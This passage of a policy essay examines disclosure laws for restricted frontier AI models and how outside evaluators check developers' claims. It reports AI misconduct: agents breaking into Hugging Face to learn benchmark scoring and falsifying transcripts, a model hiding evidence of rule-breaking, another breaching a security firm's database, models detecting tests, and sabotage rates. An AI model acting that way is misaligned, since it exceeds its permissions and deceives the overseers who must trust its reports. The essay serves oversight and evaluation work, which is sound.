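- A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days.
- A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.

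A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

The developer must send summaries of "any assessment", but this duty doesn't require it to make one. It must make an assessment if it has committed to doing so in its framework, which it writes itself. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI.

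New York copied most of this wording. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. They are due quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may share them with other government bodies. California's rule on sharing mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, so Congress might learn more about internal models from New York than from California. The New York office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, which could let it ask for more without a new law.

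New York's act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If only staff in San Francisco use a model, the act might not cover it.

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, and the governor signed it in July. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws, and the Illinois General Assembly's text sets the same thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 people and $1 billion. Developers must send summaries about internal use to the state's emergency management agency every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the summaries are confidential.

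The main new requirement in Illinois's act is an annual independent audit of whether a large developer complies with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Like California's SB 53, the act also requires an anonymous channel for worried employees, with monthly updates, though the firm presents the channel as an advance on California. New York's act has no equivalent, which is a weakness because employees may be outsiders' only source of information about a model that nobody else can use.

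### The EU rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how their developers can comply. A developer that doesn't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, a developer's report on a model must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models. Read alone, this clause covers work that the model in the report did on other models, but not work that an unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Model 2, did on the model in the report. Developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

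| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a report on a specific model | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment | Placing on the market |
| Duty on internal use | Summary of any risk assessment | Same | Same | Safety framework, and possibly a model report |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | AI Office |
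| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

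Federal law could change these rules. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require model cards and independent audits under a single national standard. President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September. It also covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

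### When partner access counts as deployment

California and New York define "deploy" in the same words. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. Illinois modelled its act on these laws, so its definition is probably similar.

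A model doesn't have to be on general sale for the disclosure rules to apply. The partners in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which looks like ordinary use by third parties. Anthropic gave its own reasons for publishing the model's system card, but SB 53 probably required it to publish something. The legal minimum is much shorter than the 244-page card. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Most of what Anthropic disclosed about early snapshots and internal incidents probably went beyond these requirements.

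It is less clear whether Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview when it gave earlier versions to outside pilot users before the card appeared. If Anthropic gave them access mainly to evaluate the model, that was not deployment. If they were mainly doing their own work, it was, and the report was due when their access began. A pilot usually serves both purposes, and the law doesn't specify whether the developer's purpose or the user's matters more.

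Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products. Publishing a model's output, as OpenAI did with 722 mathematics manuscripts, doesn't seem to make the model available. A product that sends each customer's request to a hidden model probably makes that model available. A service is harder to classify if the developer's staff run the model and deliver only the results.

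In the EU, disclosure requirements depend on whether the developer has placed the model on the market. The AI Act covers supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, even without payment. Giving a European company access for its own security work seems to qualify. A small trial is less certain to qualify, and a programme with no European partners might fall outside the rules.

### Internal and shelved models

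No state requires a public report on a model like Model 2 while only its developer uses it. The developer publishes its general framework but sends the summaries only to officials. California officials, for example, may have known about Model 2 before Anthropic's August risk report, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models is unsettled. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that it covers most models that developers use internally. Using a model usually means connecting it to tools and other software, which turns it into an "AI system". The Act treats supplying such a system for the developer's own use as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model inside such a system should count as placed on the market.

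However, the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Anthropic could argue that Model 2's research is purely internal. A regulator could reply that the research is essential to providing a product because it is used to build the next Claude.

Kwon and Casper also write that European regulators don't receive detailed reports on internal-only models, because the Code requires those reports only when a developer places a model on the market. That is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the developer should have to submit the report. Whether internal use counts also determines whether Measure 7.1 applies to the models that probably contribute most to developing their successors.

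Developers have the fewest duties for a shelved model that nobody uses. SB 53 counts storing a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the quarterly summaries cover only internal use. If OpenAI left GPT-6.1 Astra idle on its servers, the company would still have to protect the weights under its framework but wouldn't have to report on the model in a summary. If staff kept using the model, the rules for internal models would apply.

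| Situation | California and New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners use the model for their own work | Public report | Probably the same, with compliance audits from 2028 | Probably a model report to the AI Office if partners are in the EU |
| Partners mainly evaluate it | No public report | Probably the same | Unsettled |
| Only the developer uses it | Confidential summary of any risk assessment | Same, with compliance audits from 2028 | Unsettled; at least the safety framework and incident reports |
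| Shelved and unused | Protection of the weights under the framework | Probably the same | Probably no model report |

The duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model is public, but California and New York define incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. When Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report.

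A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The early versions of Mythos Preview that hid evidence of breaking rules come closer to meeting this standard. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Anthropic could reasonably have decided that its incidents fell short. The EU Code is broader here. Kwon and Casper report that it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the developer never releases the model.

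### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, before Illinois acted or Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the oversight of internal models.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper treat the word as a threshold that a developer could exploit. The problem is smaller than they suggest, because the word appears only in that one item. The requirements to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries apply to any amount of internal use. It is still unclear when testing a model becomes using it. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, which a developer might classify as development rather than use.

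Another gap is that the rules are written for finished products, while a developer can keep training an internal model and giving it new tools. A developer could assess a model in January and change it daily in February without reporting anything until the next quarterly summary, because each change looked minor. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's worst known behaviour in the weeks after staff began using the model on 24 February, and published its account on 7 April. If a quarterly summary had been sent just before 24 February, the next one would have come in late May.

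The last gap is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. California and New York have no independent way to verify the summaries, which don't have to include test results or incident records. New York requires large developers to register, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists a similar requirement in Illinois. Officials learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run.

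Illinois' audits are the biggest improvement since the paper. They address this last gap because an auditor could find that a company skipped an internal assessment its framework had promised. But the audits test compliance with the act, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. They also don't start until 2028 and happen only once a year, so they do little about continuous change. The act doesn't appear to settle scope either.

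The states' public reports won't fill the gap either. California is due to publish anonymised information about incidents from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but there are so few large developers that officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the information anonymous.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or access to sensitive systems. This fits the danger well but depends on the developer describing the model honestly. They also consider having the duties begin once the total computing power used to run a model reaches a threshold. That would be easier to verify, although a heavily used model isn't always dangerous. Combining the two seems sensible, since a developer that understated a model's work would still reach the threshold eventually.

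### A scheme for disclosure

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies in detail what a developer should disclose about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose a list covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers would report some of this publicly and the rest in confidence, at least every 90 days and whenever their internal use changed significantly.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report on all internal models to a section in each system card, because a card appears only when a developer releases something. Model 2 has no card, which supports their case.

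If a developer can't answer every question, they would give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

### What disclosure would cost

Charnock and colleagues think the main risks of disclosure are manageable. Competitors might learn about a developer's strategy, or speed up their own research after seeing how much computing power the developer devotes to internal work. The developer could reduce these risks by publishing late, giving only broad figures or requiring confidentiality agreements.

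Developers' own disclosures suggest that broad information about capabilities is not too sensitive to publish. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's hacking scores, and OpenAI's chief scientist shared a graph that included an unreleased internal model. But both companies chose what to reveal and when, and neither example shows that publishing figures on computing power would be harmless.

The security risk is harder to dismiss. Two of the four priority questions concern monitoring and other protections, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned model could use such information to avoid detection. Anthropic removed monitoring details from the public *Alignment Risk Update* for this reason. A developer can safely say that it monitors for deception, but that tells readers little. It would be better to publish the share of changes that humans review, because that percentage is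 informative and doesn't explain how to evade the review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it may belong in private reports because it could expose gaps in oversight, but that seems too cautious for a single company-wide figure.

They accept that confidentiality can't prevent all reputational harm, and cite METR's concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining themselves closely. Requiring every large developer to answer the same questions would help, but a company that looks harder for problems would still appear worse than one that doesn't. A common minimum set of tests would reduce that disadvantage.

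Charnock and colleagues don't analyse how much staff time the scheme would take, but they expect most of it to go on setting up the process, since developers could later reuse their confidential summaries. This is probably optimistic, because the laws require summaries only of assessments that already exist, while the scheme includes figures such as how long models work without human direction, which some developers would have to start recording if they don't already.

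They also believe that developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can use published frameworks as evidence if a claim later proves false. But regulators can show that a claim was false only if someone discovers what happened inside the company. California's fines are so small that the prospect of a lawsuit does little to deter developers.

### Applying the scheme to Mythos Preview

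The system card and *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview are a good test because they are among the fullest disclosures about any restricted model.

| Category | Examples from the scheme | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from public models | Detailed scores, including a large jump in hacking over Opus 4.6 |
| Usage | Tasks, time without human direction, share of changes that humans review | Main types of work, an average fourfold rise in staff productivity, and wider access described in words |
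| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, alignment scores | Gaps in monitoring, the results of METR's attempts to defeat it, and many alignment scores |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, reviews, responses to incidents | The 24-hour review before wide internal use and changes to training after incidents |

Usage is the weakest category because Anthropic blamed much of the model's added risk on wider access and lighter checking but published no figures for either. Answers to the scheme's questions about review and time without human direction would have measured the lighter checking. With the same figures for Opus 4.6, outsiders could have begun to test Anthropic's explanation of why a better-aligned model carried more risk.

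Anthropic published both documents 42 days after internal use began, within the 90-day limit. But starting to use a much more capable model is surely a significant change, so under the scheme a report would have been due in late February. That report would have included the results of the 24-hour review but not the severe incidents that monitoring found later. An early report on an internal model would therefore need a follow-up after a few weeks of real use, even if the developer had not changed the model.

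## How outsiders can check claims about a model they cannot use

A developer that fully complied with a disclosure scheme would still be reporting on its own model. Illinois's independent audits don't begin until 2028. For now, outsiders who doubt a claim about a restricted model can read the documents closely, test the models they can buy, or ask the developer for access.

### Comparing documents

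Anyone can read a model's published documentation, and the developer's corrections to it are a good place to start. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the model that actually came from Opus 4.6. It also corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected its description of one test to say that the model had an unlimited token budget rather than a limit of one million tokens. These errors are small, but the last would have misled anyone who tried to repeat the test.

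Comparing the cards for different models can expose bigger problems. The May card for Opus 4.8 gives the UK AI Security Institute's figures for continuing sabotage as 1% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for Mythos Preview. The June card for Mythos 5 still gives 1% for Opus 4.8, but only 2% for the released version of Mythos Preview. The 7% matches the figure for the later of the two early checkpoints in the April card, so it probably belongs to a version that Anthropic had already replaced, unless the institute changed its test. Mythos Preview's rate was therefore seven times that of Opus 4.8 in the May card but only twice as high in the June card, and a gap between 1% and 2% may well be chance.

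This kind of reading reveals contradictions, but it can't reveal an error that a developer repeats in every document or recover unpublished numbers, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's scores.

### Repeating the tests on the released model

When a developer compares a model on sale with a restricted one, outsiders can check the results for the model on sale. For example, the Petri audit tool is open source, so anyone can run it on Opus 4.8 with judge models from other companies. A result close to the published one suggests that the developer ran and graded the test as described. It also gives some indirect support to the restricted model's score, since the same people probably used the same methods for both.

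The support is weak, though, because an outsider who confirms Opus 4.8's score for honest work summaries will find it no easier to check Mythos Preview's much worse score, or the claim that Opus 4.8 improved on it.

An ordinary customer can't check the hacking results even for the released model, Opus 4.8. It scored zero on the Firefox test with its filters on, so a customer who also got zero would confirm that the filters work but learn nothing about the gap between the two models.

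Developers could make this check more useful by publishing the restricted model's answers as well as its scores. Outsiders could then regrade the answers, which might reveal a faulty grader. Anthropic, for example, thinks a script graded Mythos Preview's DNA designs too harshly. Publishing answers about weapons or hacking would be unwise, but most honesty tests don't pose this problem.

### Supervised access to the restricted model

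Under supervised access, outsiders run their own tests on a restricted model while the developer controls the connection. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview this way during a limited window in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. A model with a 16-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so METR had good evidence that the model was very capable but only a rough idea of how capable.

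Epoch AI also tested the model before release. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning task, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An unpublished task is useful because a model is unlikely to have seen its solution in training.

The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests measure how inclined a model is to commit sabotage. The unnamed partner in the Mythos Preview card was probably the institute, because it used the same test design. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 could usually tell the institute's real records from synthetic copies, which suggests that both could often recognise an artificial test.

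The institute had early versions of both models at first and the released versions by June. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how long the tests lasted. Anthropic presented the results in its own cards, although the institute also reports some findings itself, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in September. The institute is a government body, so it doesn't depend on the developer for income.

Governments have also tested safeguards that the public couldn't access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

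Supervised tests share a limitation with the developer's own tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, adds that results vary more when evaluators test several agents working together instead of a single model. A test of one agent would have been a poor guide to how about 1,200 agents behaved together at OpenAI in July.

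### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Outsiders with access to unpublished documents, monitoring records and staff can examine the reasoning behind a claim. They may also be able to try to defeat the company's internal monitoring and report the weaknesses they find.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In March 2026 METR reviewed the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had presented its evidence mostly clearly, but that more analysis would help in places. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February version and a revised draft from 3 March.

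METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In its review of 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it.

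METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 went on sale, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Reviewers have little evidence of that last kind for a restricted model, so if the developer's argument is weak, they have much less other evidence to rely on.

Outside checks can also be narrow. METR limited its review to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using for more than two months.

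METR published the original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and recommended that readers use the original. This is good practice because readers can see the problems that led to the changes. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although according to its *Featured Research* page, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

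METR got much closer to a restricted model's behaviour when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August.

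They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company planned to fix the problem, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

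OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI searched more broadly, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then took 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the action that produced each one. From this, it estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Other investigators could use the same test, since a company that chooses which records to share can otherwise leave out the worst ones without anyone noticing.

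METR also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. It concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, not to steal the answers, and that they had joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Outsiders would have found it very hard to learn this without the agents' written reasoning.

METR could not run the main model involved, which was unreleased. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could therefore read what the model had done but couldn't rerun it under different circumstances. Anthropic obtained its most informative evidence about Mythos 5 through such reruns.

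The agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious cases. Most transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis, and METR expects that it missed some of the model's errors. Some of the agents in the incident were also running GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no sign that this skewed the findings, but repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a sensible precaution.

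OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report contained more than 100. METR writes that the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

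METR would like fuller investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the proposed fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that such work could take weeks or months.

All this access depended on OpenAI's consent. A lawsuit may produce evidence without the company's consent, because a court can order it to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

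### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch training as it happens and follow up on a surprising result without negotiating each request. They could also check whether a company follows its safety framework, which a test of the model can't show.

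Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture seems not to meet.

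Control over publication has been harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports but said it normally redacts confidential information.

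On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removes and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of evaluator. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less, and those in the lowest need permission to publish.

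This is the best access any outsider is known to have to a leading laboratory's restricted models. Its main weakness may be that Anthropic can redact architectural details. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, that design would be a trade secret and also one of the most important facts about the model's safety.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, on narrower terms. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they do not meet Altman's pledge:

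- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment.
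- Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that are only in internal use.
- Goodfire, which specialises in examining models' internal activity, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

The limit on Transluce matters most for restricted models, because it prevents publication about the models that outsiders can't test. thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and that they lack access to the company's Slack messages.

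Evaluators also need a developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told reporters they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

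| Check | Access | Time | Control over publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests | Early, then released versions of the models | Not found | Anthropic presented the results in its cards | Government body |
| METR's May review | Unpublished material | Not found | METR published two versions | None for risk assessments |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Records and nine researchers, but not the main model | Six days | OpenAI could redact non-public information | None, but about $400,000 in credits |
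| METR inside Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Since October | No approval needed, limited redactions | None for risk assessments |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Not found |

### Testing after release

If a developer later sells a restricted model, anyone can test it, and no agreement limits what they publish. Such testing is the strongest check on how a model behaves with customers. It became possible for Google's Gemini 4 Argon after thirteen days.

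Testing a model after its release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use, and it can't show what the model did during that time. The developer may also have trained the model further or added filters, so customers would be testing something different from what the original card described. A developer could solve this by keeping the old snapshot and letting auditors run it a year or two later, when its secrets are worth less. OpenAI encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face incident, which may leave this option open.

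### Proving which model a tester had

These tests are of little use if the tester had a different model from the one in the card. The shift from 7% to 2% for Mythos Preview shows how much this can matter. Anthropic refers to the final snapshot in the introduction to the Opus 4.8 card but gives no identifier that a tester could compare.

A snapshot identifier is a label, such as a name and a date, for one saved version of a model. Printing it beside every score would let readers see when two scores came from different versions. But the developer writes the label and could attach it to the wrong model, by accident or on purpose.

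A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is harder to get wrong. A program reads the whole file of weights and calculates a short string of characters from it. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single parameter produces a completely different one. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, so publishing it gives nothing away. An auditor could use it like this:

1. Before testing, the developer calculates the hash of the snapshot and publishes it or lodges it with a regulator. It does the same for a file that lists the filters and standing instructions.
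2. The tester calculates the hash of the weights on the computer that answers its questions, and reports it with the results.
3. The developer prints the hash beside each score in the system card.
4. An auditor later calculates the hash of the model that staff or customers use, and compares it with the one in the card.

The tester must be sure that the computer it checked is the one answering its questions. Some secure processors can sign a statement of the software and data they have loaded, which would help the tester confirm this. A tester with only a remote connection could instead record the probabilities the model gives to its answers on fixed questions and compare them with the probabilities it gives later. This is weaker evidence because a closely related model might give similar numbers. A compressed copy of the model would have a different hash even if it behaved almost identically,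 so the developer would have to explain how the two were related.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to publish fingerprints for their restricted models. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident refers to the main model by a label that OpenAI supplied. Publishing a hash would be an easy improvement.

### What 2,300 clean sessions can show

Suppose that a tester has the right model and runs 2,300 independent sessions that are representative of real use. None shows a particular behaviour. If the true rate of the behaviour is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 2,300 times. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

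*(1 − p)^2,300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/2,300 ≈ 0.13%*

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. If the true rate were above 0.13%, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A rate of 0.13% would still mean about 13,000 instances in ten million sessions.

Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos Preview also had about 2,300 sessions, but they came from about 1,150 scenarios, each run twice. If a model tends to behave the same way each time it is given a scenario, the second session adds little information. Evaluation awareness weakens the bound further, because good behaviour in a session the model recognises as a test is little evidence of how it behaves in real use. The judge may also miss some instances. The table shows the combined effect of these problems on a clean result, using the 29% figure for unstated awareness and an invented miss rate of 50%.

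| Assumption, added to those above it | Useful sessions | Upper bound | Possible instances in ten million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions independent and representative | 2,300 | 0.13% | 13,000 |
| Second session on each scenario adds nothing | 1,150 | 0.26% | 26,000 |
| Model suspects a test in 29% of sessions | About 820 | 0.37% | 37,000 |
| Judge misses half of all instances | About 410 | 0.73% | 73,000 |

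The 29% may be too low for this purpose, since Anthropic found some unstated awareness of being tested in most full sessions. If a model recognised every session as a test and behaved well for that reason, the audit would give no bound on its behaviour in real use.

No calculation can correct for situations that the testers never thought of. Anthropic's tests before July included nothing like the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems, so running them many more times might not have revealed the problem. But auditors write many scenarios to provoke particular kinds of bad behaviour, and for those behaviours, clean results may be more reassuring than clean results from the same number of ordinary sessions.

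Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million sessions without an incident. Only records of real use are likely to supply that many, so evaluators have good reason to ask for them. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts was more than large enough, but an earlier, smaller search had missed an incident, and a search of any size finds only what its method can detect.

### A checklist for reading a system card

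- Find out which snapshot and configuration produced each score, especially when a table compares two models.
- If you can't run the baseline model, look for an outside test of it. Without one, treat its score as the developer's claim.
- Check whether outside testers had the final version, how long they had it and who could change what they published.
- Look for payments or other business between the tester and the developer.
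- When a developer reports no cases of a behaviour, divide 3 by the number of independent sessions, then ask how many of them the model might have recognised as tests.
- Look for evidence from real use, and check how much of that use the developer monitored.
- Compare the score with earlier and later cards, and read the list of corrections.
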